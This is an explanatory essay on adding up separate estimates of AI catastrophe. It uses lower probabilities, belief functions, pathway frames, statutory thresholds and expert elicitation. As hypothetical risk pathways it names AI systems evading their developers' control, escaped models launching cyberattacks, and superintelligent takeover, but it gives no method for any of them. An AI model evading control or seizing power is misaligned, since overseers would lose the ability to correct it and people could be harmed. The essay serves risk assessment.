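# Adding up separate estimates of AI catastrophe: lower probabilities, belief functions and when a sum is unsafe

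## What lower probabilities and belief functions are, and why they do not add

Analysts who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe usually work on one pathway at a time. A pathway is a distinct way in which AI systems could cause a catastrophe, such as an attacker using a model to build a weapon, or developers losing control of a system they have deployed. Each pathway has its own specialists, evidence and estimate. Ministers or insurers who ask for one figure covering all the pathways mostly want the total exposure, which is the probability that at least one pathway leads to catastrophe within a stated period.

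Ordinary probabilities can be added when the events cannot both happen. But estimates of AI risk make poor ordinary probabilities, because so much of the uncertainty behind them is lack of knowledge. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, cites a study whose "skeptics" put the chance of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 0.001 and whose "concerned" group put it at 0.25. With only one number per group, nobody can tell how much of that 250-fold gap comes from evidence and how much from different assumptions about what they don't know.

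Lower probabilities and belief functions both give an event two numbers, one for how far the evidence supports it and one for how far the evidence leaves it possible. The gap between them shows how much the evidence leaves undecided. Because support that an event lacks does not have to go to its opposite, the supporting numbers do not add like ordinary probabilities. The support for "one or the other" can exceed the sum of the support for each, so a sum of pathway figures can fall short of the total even when the pathways exclude one another.

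Mathematicians proved most of what follows decades ago. *Introduction to the theory of belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) lists reliability, risk analysis, medicine, defence, finance and climate change among the fields that have used these results. There is very little work applying them to AI. Lohn wrote in May 2026 that he had yet to see belief functions explored for AI risk.

### From one probability to a set of them

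Call two events disjoint if they cannot both happen. Ordinary probability is additive, which means that for disjoint A and B

p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B).

An event A and its opposite are disjoint and cover every case, so p(not A) = 1 − p(A). An analyst who gives a catastrophe a probability of 3% therefore gives its absence 97%, even if she has seen almost no evidence of safety.

A lower probability relaxes this by starting from a set of probability distributions, all of those that the evidence allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) offers the picture of a committee, each of whose members holds one complete and ordinary probability distribution. The lower probability of an event is the smallest value that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest:

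lower(A) = min p(A), upper(A) = max p(A), over all p in the set.

(For infinite sets the minimum becomes an infimum, which makes no difference here.) The member of the set that gives A the highest probability also gives "not A" the lowest, so upper(A) = 1 − lower(not A), and each function determines the other.

The encyclopedia's standard illustration is an urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous. It holds ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the other sixty blue or yellow in an unknown mix. There may be no blue marbles, so the lower probability of drawing blue is 0, and the same is true of yellow. But sixty of the ninety marbles are certain to be blue or yellow, so the lower probability of "blue or yellow" is 2/3, while the separate lower probabilities add up to 0.

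The general proof takes two lines. Let A and B be disjoint.

1. For every p in the set, p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) ≥ lower(A) + lower(B).
2. The smallest value of the left side obeys the same inequality, so lower(A or B) ≥ lower(A) + lower(B).

This property is called superadditivity. The second line is an equality only when a single distribution gives both A and B their lowest probabilities in the set. No such distribution exists for the urn, because fewer blue marbles mean more yellow ones.

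Run the same argument with maximums and the inequality turns round: upper(A or B) ≤ upper(A) + upper(B). Upper probabilities are subadditive.

Invented figures show how this could affect a pathway estimate. Let A be "the first AI catastrophe comes through an attack" and B be "the first AI catastrophe comes through loss of control", so that A and B are disjoint. An analyst has two models of the world and no grounds for preferring either. In one, A has a probability of 4% and B 1%, and in the other, A has 1% and B 4%. The lower probability of each event is 1%, so the lower probabilities sum to 2%. But "A or B" has a probability of 5% in both models, so its lower and upper probabilities are both 5%. The upper probabilities of A and B are 4% each and sum to 8%, which is three points too high, just as the lower sum is three points too low.

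How large can the error get? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* to the same article gives a chain of inequalities for disjoint events, following the statistician Peter Walley:

upper(A) + upper(B) ≥ upper(A or B) ≥ upper(A) + lower(B) ≥ lower(A or B) ≥ lower(A) + lower(B).

Subtracting lower(A) + lower(B) from the last three terms shows that the sum of two lower probabilities falls short of the true lower probability by at most upper(A) − lower(A), the width of A's interval. By symmetry, the error is also at most the width of B's interval, so the narrower interval sets the limit. In the example, both intervals are three points wide and the error is three points, the largest error those widths allow. If one pathway has a tight estimate, adding its lower figure to another's causes little error.

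### Mass, belief and plausibility

Belief functions also produce this kind of pair, but they are built from what each piece of evidence implies. The analyst first defines a frame, which is a list of mutually exclusive and exhaustive outcomes. She then spreads one unit of evidence over the frame, and she may give a share to a set of outcomes without dividing it among the members. The share given to a set B is called its mass, written m(B). Masses are never negative and sum to one.

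Two sums over the masses give the belief and the plausibility of an event A:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over every non-empty set B that lies wholly inside A,

Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over every set B that shares at least one outcome with A.

Belief, Bel(A), counts the evidence that implies A, and plausibility, Pl(A), counts the evidence compatible with A. Evidence incompatible with A implies not A, so Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A). Upper and lower probabilities are related in the same way.

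Pichon gives a military example in which one of five targets, two cities and three bases, will be attacked. An ally reports over a radio link that the target is either the first city or the first base. There is a 0.1 probability that the link is out of order, in which case the report is worthless. So a mass of 0.9 goes to the pair and 0.1 to the whole frame of five targets. Belief in the pair is 0.9, but belief in the first city and belief in the first base are both 0, because the report favours neither.

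Here one can see exactly where superadditivity comes from. Any set inside A is also inside "A or B", and so is any set inside B. But a set that straddles the two, with outcomes from each and none from outside, counts towards "A or B" and towards neither part. For disjoint events, then,

Bel(A or B) = Bel(A) + Bel(B) + the straddling mass.

If all the mass is on single outcomes, none of it is on a set that lies partly inside an event and partly outside it, so belief and plausibility are the same ordinary probability. At the other extreme, all the mass is on the whole frame, which represents total ignorance. Every event except the frame itself then has belief 0, and every nonempty event has plausibility 1.

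Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, argues for representing ignorance as zero belief in every possibility. Suppose three sheets of paper each carry a proposition, exactly one of which is true, and you cannot read any of them. By symmetry, you believe each proposition to the same degree. You also have no reason to believe the third more or less than "the first or the second", so your belief in a pair must equal your belief in a single proposition. Superadditivity makes your belief in the pair at least twice your belief in a single proposition, so both must be zero, which no probability function allows.

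### A die with three unseen sides

Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Each of the three unseen sides is either starred or blank. The roll is fair, so each side carries a sixth of the mass. That puts 1/6 on {star}, 2/6 on {blank} and 3/6 on {star, blank}.

| Event | Bel | Pl |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 1/6 | 4/6 |
| Blank | 2/6 | 5/6 |
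| Star or blank | 1 | 1 |

The separate beliefs add up to one half, while belief in "star or blank" is 1, since every side is one or the other. The missing half is the mass of the three unseen sides. It lies on the pair {star, blank}, which here is the whole frame, so it fully supports "star or blank" without favouring either outcome. The plausibilities add up to 9/6, which is more than 1, because each includes the unseen half.

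A set of distributions gives the same answers. The die has between one and four stars, so the probability of a star lies between 1/6 and 4/6. That probability is lowest if all three unseen sides are blank, while the probability of a blank is lowest, at 2/6, if all three are starred. No die can satisfy both conditions, so no single distribution gives both minima, which is the condition for strict inequality from the proof.

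An analyst who had to name one probability might say 1/3, as Lohn notes, because one of the three visible sides has a star. That assumes the unseen sides resemble the seen ones. It may be a sensible guess, but she would also say 1/3 if she had examined all six sides and found two stars, so a reader given only the number couldn't tell which she had done.

The example depends on the choice of frame. Suppose an unseen side might carry a moon. The frame now has three outcomes, the unseen half of the mass goes to {star, blank, moon}, and belief in "star or blank" drops to 1/2, the sum of the beliefs in "star" and in "blank". Ignorance that extends to outcomes outside the two events adds nothing to belief in their union. A frame for AI risk will normally include "no catastrophe", so general ignorance about the future does not make pathway beliefs superadditive. They become superadditive only when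 evidence points to some pathway without showing which one.

### Lower probabilities that are not belief functions

Every belief function is a lower probability. Among all the probability distributions that give each event at least its belief, the minimum probability of an event is its belief (Bel) and the maximum is its plausibility (Pl). Fagin and Halpern (2013) state this as a theorem in *A new approach to updating beliefs* and say that Arthur Dempster, the statistician who began the theory, already knew it. The converse is false, because some sets of distributions have lower probabilities that no assignment of masses can reproduce.

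The field uses three nested classes, the widest of which is the coherent lower probabilities. These are the ones that arise as the minimum over some set of distributions. Superadditivity is necessary for coherence but not sufficient. *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions* (Miranda, 2025) gives an example with three outcomes whose stated lower probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with 0.6 for each pair. The lower probabilities of disjoint events never add up to more than the lower probability of their union, but the numbers are still incoherent. The probabilities of the two pairs that contain the first outcome must total at least 1.2. That total counts the first outcome twice and the other two once each. Since the three outcomes' probabilities sum to 1, the first must have a probability of at least 0.2, so the stated bound of 0.1 is too low.

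Inside the coherent class are the 2-monotone lower probabilities. They satisfy

lower(A or B) + lower(A and B) ≥ lower(A) + lower(B)

for all events, including those that overlap. When A and B are disjoint the second term vanishes and plain superadditivity remains. Belief functions are the innermost class. They obey the corresponding inequality for three events, for four, and for any number, and in a finite frame this is equivalent to having masses that are never negative.

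*Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) gives the best-known example of a lower probability that is not 2-monotone and so cannot be a belief function. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Heads has probability 1/2 on each toss. The lower probability of two heads is 0, which happens if the second toss always reverses the first. The lower probability of at least one head is 1/2, which happens if the second toss always copies the first. 2-monotonicity would require these two lower probabilities to add up to at least the sum of the probabilities of heads on each toss, but 0 + 1/2 is less than 1/2 + 1/2.

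The coin example also applies, with catastrophe through a pathway in place of heads, to an analyst who has a firm probability for each of two pathways but does not know how they depend on each other. The tightest lower bounds she can state are coherent, but they do not form a belief function. Both events could also occur, so superadditivity, which covers only mutually exclusive events, does not make the sum a safe lower bound. If her figures are 10% and 5%, the lower probability of at least one catastrophe is 10%, and the sum of 15% overstates it.

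Taking the minimum across a panel of experts can also produce a lower probability that is not a belief function. Miranda gives three distributions over three outcomes: (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). Suppose they come from three forecasters. The minimum is 0.2 for each outcome, 0.6 for each pair and 1 for all three. To match these minimums, each single outcome needs a mass of 0.2. Each pair then has 0.4 from its two outcomes and needs another 0.2 of its own. These masses add up to 1.2, so the whole frame would need a mass of −0.2 to bring the total to 1, but a mass is a share of evidence and cannot be negative.

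It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Walley reports that, in his experience, most of the coherent lower probabilities that occur in applications are not 2-monotone, while Miranda writes that almost all models in the literature are 2-monotone. Walley may be counting the judgements people actually make, and Miranda the families of models that mathematicians find convenient. Walley's remark seems more relevant to pathway estimates, because his coin example closely resembles that problem.

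### Betting rates or strength of evidence

What does a lower probability of 0.2 mean? There are two main answers, and they come from different traditions.

Walley interprets lower and upper probabilities as prices for a ticket that pays 1 if A happens and nothing otherwise. The lower probability of A is the highest price you are prepared to pay for the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which you would sell it (Miranda, *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*). Bruno de Finetti's older theory required the two prices to be equal, which gives ordinary probability. Walley lets them differ, so you may decline to trade at prices in between.

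On this reading, superadditivity is the commonsense rule that you would pay at least as much for two tickets together as for the two separately. If you would pay 1/6 for a ticket on star and 2/6 for a ticket on blank, you would pay at least 1/2 for both. In fact, you should pay anything up to 1 for both, because one ticket pays out whenever the other loses.

The other answer is about evidence. *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (Dempster, 1967) starts with an ordinary probability on one space and a mapping from each point in that space to a set of points in another. In Pichon's radio link example, the probabilities apply to the states of the link, and each state corresponds to a set of possible targets. Glenn Shafer turned this into a general theory of degrees of belief in his 1976 book. His retrospective, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (Shafer,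 2016), describes measuring evidence against a scale of imaginary witnesses, each reliable with a known probability. Believing A to degree 0.7 means having evidence for A as strong as the word of a witness who is reliable seven times in ten.

Smets's murder case shows how belief functions differ from ordinary probability. A witness whom you consider 0.7 reliable testifies that the killer is a man. For a Bayesian who starts from even odds, the killer is certainly a man if the witness is reliable and is a man with probability one half if not, which gives 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. Smets assigns a belief of 0.7 to the killer being a man and 0 to the killer being a woman. He leaves out the 0.15 because nobody picked the killer at random from a population that is half male.

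Shafer insists that the betting account is a different theory from his, and in *Constructive Probability* (1981) he adds that the idea of betting cannot by itself determine which rule to use when new information arrives. The distinction starts to matter when the numbers change. While they stay fixed, it can look purely philosophical, because the theorem in Fagin and Halpern guarantees a matching set of distributions for any belief function.

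Fagin and Halpern show this with an old puzzle. One of three prisoners, chosen at random, will receive a pardon, and the other two will die. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer truthfully answers "b". How likely is it now that a lives?

If c has the pardon, the jailer had to say "b", but if a has it, he could have said "b" or "c", and we don't know how he chooses. Let α be the probability that he says "b" in that case. Then a survives with probability α/(1 + α), which runs from 0 to 1/2 as α runs from 0 to 1. Someone who represents this uncertainty with a set of distributions updates each one and reports the interval [0, 1/2].

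Dempster's rule of conditioning moves masses instead. The 1/3 on "a lives" covers both of the jailer's possible answers, and all of it shifts to "a lives and the jailer says b". The 1/3 on "b lives" disappears and the 1/3 on "c lives" stays. Rescaling the remaining masses gives a probability of exactly 1/2 that a lives, rather than an interval. Fagin and Halpern point out that this is also the probability if the jailer says "b" whenever he can, and they call the process behind it "somewhat unnatural".

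Smets would not accept that as a refutation. In his example, one circuit in a machine has failed. Type A circuits are green and type B circuits are white or pink, and a sensor reports that the failed circuit is not pink. He sees no reason to change your belief that it is type A, and moving the masses leaves that belief unchanged. Updating a set of distributions would let the probability of type A rise as far as 1, because for all you know every type B circuit is pink. His intuition is reasonable if colour has nothing to do with chance. In the jailer's case the report involves a choice, and the interval seems to better reflect what you don't know.

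The same split appears when an analyst has two sources on one pathway, one supporting a catastrophe to degree 0.1 and the other to degree 0.2, with no evidence against it from either. If these are correct lower bounds on a single probability, then the probability is at least 0.2 and the weaker source adds nothing. If the sources are independent witnesses, each reliable with the stated probability, the event lacks support only when both are unreliable. That has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the combined belief is 0.28. This calculation, which Shafer traces to the seventeenth-century bishop George Hooper, is a simple case of Dempster's rule for multiplying the masses of independent sources. Lohn likewise warns against reading belief and plausibility as bounds on a probability after combining conflicting experts. Before combining pathway figures, an analyst therefore has to ask whether an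 expert's 0.2 means "the probability is at least this" or "my evidence is this strong".

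## Deciding what the total counts and listing the pathways

An expert's estimate of 0.2 also needs a clearly defined event. "The probability of an AI-enabled attack" leaves open how much harm the attack must do, by what date, and whether the expert assumes that no other catastrophe has come first. If two specialists interpret these points differently, no formula can properly combine their figures, so the analyst should settle them before asking for numbers.

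### Threshold, period and starting assumption

Decision-makers can use a figure such as the probability that a system exceeds a stated level of harm within a stated time, write Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. California law offers a ready-made level of harm. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and the law firm Goodwin, in *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), calls it the first law in the country on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The policy archive AGORA holds the enacted text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A catastrophic risk, in that text, is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of lost or damaged property. The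 harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

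The definition specifies no time period and no probability above which a risk becomes unacceptable. It also covers only one developer's models, so an analyst estimating a whole country's exposure has to include every developer.

Small changes in wording change which events the total counts. A footnote in Jackson and colleagues gives California's threshold as more than 50 deaths, which omits serious injuries and the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. An expert who used the footnote's definition would leave out an attack that seriously injured 200 people and killed nobody, although the statute covers it.

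The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires a judgement on the total but sets no numerical threshold of this kind. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign up must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk from a model. They must then determine whether each identified risk and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable, with a safety margin. Developers may follow the Code or show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

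The Code gives no formula for combining separate risks into an overall risk, and its glossary does not define "overall systemic risk". Estimates may also be words such as "moderate", which cannot be added. Even with numerical estimates, a developer that accepts any single risk below 1% could accept ten risks of 0.9% each and have an overall risk as high as 9%.

The estimates must also cover the same period. Suppose one team puts the chance of an attack catastrophe at 1% a year, and another puts the chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe at 5% a decade. If the 1% holds in every year that has not already had such an attack, the ten-year figure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, which makes the attack catastrophe the more likely of the two over a decade. But a constant yearly chance is a doubtful assumption for AI. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models are snapshots of a likely attack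 on an assumed defence, and that one such attack might not represent even a single year. Asking experts directly about the chosen period is safer.

The last choice is whether each estimate is unconditional or assumes that no earlier catastrophe has occurred. An expert on loss of control may well picture a world that has come through the risk of attack unharmed. Her figure is then conditional, and it needs scaling down before it joins the total:

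p(A or B) = p(A) + (1 − p(A)) × p(B, given no A).

If the probability of an attack is 4% and the probability of loss of control given no attack is 5%, the total is 8.8%, and simply adding the two figures gives 9%, which is close enough. If the probabilities are 40% and 50%, the total is 70%, but the simple sum is 90%.

### From a list of pathways to disjoint outcomes

One way to find the pathways is to build a fault tree, a method from the nuclear industry. The analyst starts from the catastrophe and works backwards, asking at each step which failures must happen together and which would be enough alone. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) traces a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election back to causes such as convincing synthetic media, human checks that miss the fakes, and recommendation algorithms that spread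 them. The smallest combinations of failures that produce the final event are called minimal cut sets, and each can serve as a pathway.

A fault tree suits a catastrophe that somebody has already thought of. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses a taxonomy to look for less familiar ones. The taxonomy covers what a system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. The assessor looks for hazards under every heading, rather than just picking scenarios that people commonly discuss.

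Either method gives a list whose entries can overlap. Two cut sets may share a failure. A model that escapes its developer's control and then runs a cyberattack by itself fits two of SB 53's three kinds of conduct, so anyone who adds the probabilities of the three kinds will count that incident twice. The EU Code describes its types of risk, which include risks to public health and to public security, as "distinct but in some cases overlapping".

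An analyst can remove the overlap by classifying each catastrophe by the pathway that crosses the threshold first. With two pathways, the outcomes are "attack first", "loss of control first" and "no catastrophe". With n pathways, there are n + 1 outcomes. They are disjoint as long as the analyst has a rule for ties. Such a rule could count an escaped model that builds a weapon as loss of control unless a person directed the work.

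The alternative is to list every combination of pathways that could occur. Each pathway either crosses the threshold or does not, so n pathways give 2ⁿ outcomes. Here are invented figures for two pathways, with a 10% chance of an attack catastrophe in total and a 5% chance of loss of control:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Attack only | 8% |
| Loss of control only | 3% |
| Both | 2% |
| Neither | 87% |

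The probability of at least one catastrophe is 8 + 3 + 2 = 13%. Adding the original 10% and 5% gives 15%, which counts the 2% for "both" twice. To fill in the table, the analyst needs to know how likely the pathways are to occur together, which is a question of dependence.

The same figures show how the "first to cross" version affects a belief function. Suppose the analyst accepts the table but cannot tell which catastrophe would come first when both occur. The analyst then assigns the 2% for both to the pair {attack first, loss of control first} without dividing it. Belief in "attack first" is 8%, belief in "loss of control first" is 3%, and belief in "one or the other first" is 13%. The last exceeds the sum of the first two by two points, a straddling mass that comes entirely from not knowing the order.

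"First to cross" produces fewer outcomes. Ten pathways give 11 outcomes, compared with 1,024 if every combination of pathways is listed. The difference is far greater for belief functions, because they can assign mass to any non-empty set of outcomes. There are 2,047 such sets for 11 outcomes, and for 1,024 outcomes the number of sets has 309 digits.

The disadvantage is that each figure depends on all the others. With the 40% attack risk and the 50% risk of loss of control given no attack, the probability of "loss of control first" is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, if any attack catastrophe would come early in the period. If better safeguards cut the attack risk to 10%, the probability of "loss of control first" rises to 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%, although the risk of loss of control given no attack is still 50%. A minister who followed only that number would wrongly conclude that loss of control had become more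 dangerous. The total correctly falls, from 70% to 55%.

### Harms that reach the threshold only together

Even when outcomes are disjoint, "at least one pathway crosses the threshold" may be the wrong total. Suppose two AI-related harms are certain to happen within the period, and each reaches 0.6 of the threshold. Each has zero probability of crossing it alone, so the probability that at least one crosses is also zero. But their combined harm is 1.2 times the threshold, so it is certain to exceed it. If each harm instead had an independent 10% chance of occurring, the probability that their combined harm exceeds the threshold would be 1%, while the separate probabilities would still be zero.

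The analyst has asked about the wrong event and can fix this by asking about the combined harm. This problem is separate from the superadditivity of lower probabilities. Every figure in the example is an ordinary, exactly known probability, so a belief function would give the same zeros.

She can get limits on the answer without a full model. Harms are never negative, so if one pathway crosses the threshold alone, the combined harm crosses it as well. And if the harm from n pathways adds up to more than the threshold, at least one pathway must have caused more than 1/n of it. Writing t for the threshold,

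p(some pathway > t) ≤ p(combined harm > t) ≤ p(some pathway > t/n).

So when there are two pathways, it is worth also asking experts how likely each is to cause harm above half the threshold. If the probability that at least one pathway passes the full threshold is 5%, and the probability that at least one passes half of it is 9%, then the probability that their combined harm passes the full threshold is between 5% and 9%.

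Whether to add harms together depends on what the total is for. SB 53 does not add them across incidents, so two separate attacks that kill 30 people each are not a catastrophe under the statute, although 60 people are dead. It also does not combine deaths and injuries with property damage, so one incident that seriously injures 40 people and destroys $900 million of property falls short on both measures. A health ministry or an insurer would probably want to count both cases. The EU Code is closer to their view, since it lists the potential to trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions as a characteristic of systemic risks.

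*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as an overt takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one, in which AI gradually weakens economic and political structures until a triggering event causes irreversible collapse. If that account is right, adding up harms may understate the danger, because a shock does more damage to a society that earlier harms have weakened. The limits above hold only if each expert's figures include that extra damage. An expert who imagines each shock hitting today's society will leave it out.

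### Why percentiles of harm do not add

Many analysts report a high percentile of the loss instead of the probability that the loss crosses a threshold. The 95th percentile is the smallest amount that the loss has at least a 95% probability of not exceeding.

Suppose two independent events each have a 4% chance of causing a loss of 100 and otherwise cause no loss. Each loss is zero with probability 96%, so its 95th percentile is zero. The chance that at least one loss occurs is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the total is zero with a probability of only 92.16%. The 95th percentile of the total is therefore 100, even though the separate 95th percentiles add up to zero.

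At the 99th percentile, the error goes the other way:

| Percentile | Each loss | Sum of the two | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 99th | 100 | 200 | 100 |

The probability that both losses happen together is 0.16%, which is too low to affect the 99th percentile of the total. The sum of percentiles is therefore neither cautious nor incautious in general. It is exact if the two losses always happen together, but making the addition easier is not a good reason to assume that they do.

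Expected losses add, whatever the dependence between them. Each loss here has an expected value of 4, so the total has an expected value of 8. But people who worry about catastrophes often care about the tail, and a certain loss of 8 has the same expected value as a 1% chance of losing 800.

In current work on AI, Jackson and colleagues review a method by Murray and colleagues that uses simulation to put an uncertainty interval on each scenario's expected annual damage. The ends of those intervals are percentiles, so adding up the upper ends does not give the upper end for the total. To get that, the analyst would have to simulate the scenarios together, add up the damage within each run, and read the percentiles from those totals.

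### Pathways that nobody listed

All of this assumes that the list is complete, and for AI it almost certainly isn't. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance, and combined the discussion with their own later analysis. They limited the scope to catastrophic misuse, mainly through cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and to some kinds of loss of control. They aimed to set out open questions, including how much of the range of possible scenarios a model can realistically cover.

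Jackson and colleagues argue that any modelling effort has to pick a narrow subset of scenarios, so its output may systematically understate the aggregate risk, and many current methods may in effect give lower bounds. They also found no objective criterion for a "sufficient" set of scenarios. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has established taxonomies of attacks, and loss of control has no historical cases to check a list against. Touzet and colleagues similarly report that published AI scenarios tend to stay within one domain, such as cyber or biological threats, and usually leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm.

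These are expert judgements, and nobody has measured how much risk the lists leave out. There is good reason not to read "lower bound" too literally, because leaving out a pathway makes the total too low only if the sum is otherwise correct.

If the listed estimates are too high, or if two of them include the same incident, the total can exceed the true risk even when some pathways are missing from the list.

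Another way of estimating the risk errs in the opposite direction. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) starts from the ways humanity could survive. AI might hit a technical plateau, or society might stop its development (a "cultural plateau"). Failing that, very powerful systems might have goals compatible with human survival, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The analyst estimates the probability that the first story fails, then the probability that each later story fails given that all the earlier ones have. If there are no other ways to survive, the product of these four probabilities is the probability of catastrophe. With a 90% chance of failure at each step, the product is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

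The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, objects that the list may be incomplete. His example is a world with many superhuman systems, some of them hostile and beyond human control, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Humanity survives even though no plateau has occurred, the systems do not share human goals, and people cannot disable them. If this fifth story has a 20% chance of holding when the other four fail, the probability of catastrophe drops from 66% to 52%.

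Dung argues that adding a story to cover every other way of surviving makes the list complete only in logic. A scenario affects an estimate only if the estimator has thought of it, and nobody can put a probability on a collection of scenarios without some idea of what is in it. He proposes using both methods. Stories of destruction give a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe and stories of survival give an upper bound, because both lists will miss some stories. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong. As with the workshop's lower bounds, these bounds hold only if the estimates for the listed stories are sound.

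### What can go on "other"

A frame has to be exhaustive, so the analyst needs a residual outcome, "other pathway first", alongside the named pathways and "no catastrophe". Suppose the evidence gives 3% support to "attack first" and 2% to "loss of control first". She must then decide what to do with the remaining 95%.

If she puts the remaining 95% on "no catastrophe", she is asserting that her list is complete. If she moves two points of it to "other" because zero looks too low, the total becomes 7%, and a reader cannot see that two of the seven points have no evidence behind them. A belief function lets her put the 95% on the pair {other, no catastrophe}. Belief in a catastrophe is then 5% and its plausibility is 100%. This range is honest, but an upper limit of 100% is not useful.

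To lower the plausibility of a catastrophe, she needs evidence against all pathways at once, including the ones she has not thought of. Survival stories can provide it, since a technical plateau would block unknown routes to extinction as well as known ones. If such arguments support "no catastrophe" to 80%, only 15% stays on the pair, and the plausibility of a catastrophe falls to 20%. But a plateau does little to limit the risk at California's threshold, because AI that stopped improving tomorrow could still help someone kill 51 people.

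An analyst can also estimate "other" without knowing what is in it, which makes Dung's answer look slightly too strong. The EU Code lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the things a safety margin should take into account. The analyst could take a list of pathways from two years ago and count the later incidents that fit none of them. If 6 out of 40 incidents did not fit, and catastrophes fell outside the list at the same rate, the 5% from named pathways would be 85% of the total, and the total would be about 5.9%.

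Small incidents may be a poor guide to catastrophes, and participants in the workshop worried about biased reporting in incident data. Wisakanto and colleagues call for an "ample buffer" against unforeseeable risks, and 0.9 percentage points may be too small. The analyst can list this figure on a separate line, with the incident count beside it, so that readers who distrust the data can subtract it.

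## Getting a lower and an upper estimate for each pathway

After listing the outcomes, the analyst can take them to the experts. Most surveys collect only a probability for each outcome. Lohn would also ask how strong the evidence is that the outcome will occur, and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

### Asking for a triplet

Lohn writes the answers as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty in catastrophe, N is certainty in no catastrophe and I is ignorance. The three sum to one, so C and N determine I. In belief function terms, C is the belief in a catastrophe, and the plausibility of a catastrophe is C + I, which equals 1 − N. The die with three unseen sides has the triplet [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

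Suppose an expert puts the evidence for "attack first" at 0.03 and the evidence against it at 0.90. Her triplet is [0.03, 0.90, 0.07], so the lower estimate is 3% and the upper is 10%. If she instead answers 0.3 and 0.8, the two add up to 1.1 and no triplet fits. She has probably answered one of the questions with a probability, and the analyst should ask her again. The question should also mention that evidence that loss of control will come sooner counts against "attack first", because a biosecurity specialist may not think of that otherwise.

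Experts can also state lower and upper probabilities directly, as climate scientists have done for five tipping points. The IDEA protocol, in which experts investigate, discuss and then estimate, asks for a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, point out that if the probability describes how often something happens, the bounds can be percentiles of the expert's distribution for that frequency, but for a one-off event, critics can object that the bounds have no operational definition. Lohn's questions at least define what each number should measure, as would Walley's buying and selling prices, although nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct.

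The triplet also changes what a disagreement between experts can mean. Lohn returns to the skeptics' 0.001 and the concerned group's 0.25 and shows that both could rest on the same belief in catastrophe:

| Group | C | N | I | Plausibility | C/(C+N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

The last column shows the probability that Lohn's formula gives for each triplet. With these triplets, the groups agree completely about the case for catastrophe. They disagree about the case against it, which the skeptics find far stronger, and about how much they don't know.

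Lohn presents this only as a mathematical possibility. A study of the two groups suggests that their beliefs did differ. The concerned group was influenced by the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct, while the skeptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. That may mean the groups handled ignorance differently, but nobody asked them a question that would measure this.

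### Turning a triplet into one probability

Some readers will still want a single number. One option is C/(C+N), which drops the ignorance and rescales what is left. This has the same effect as dividing the ignorance between catastrophe and no catastrophe in the ratio C to N. Another option is to divide the ignorance equally, which gives C + I/2. Smets called this conversion pignistic, from the Latin for a wager, because he meant it for situations where someone has to bet.

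The two rules can give very different estimates. For the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], C/(C+N) is 0.25, while the equal split gives 0.001 + 0.498 = 0.499. Lohn's footnote uses the first rule but also describes ignorance as effectively a uniform prior of 0.5, which sounds like the second. The two can be consistent if the expert starts from even odds and treats the ratio of C to N as a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the evidence fits a coming catastrophe than no catastrophe. But on that reading, 0.001 against 0.003 shifts her estimate by the same amount as 0.25 against 0.75, although the second case contains 250 times as much evidence.

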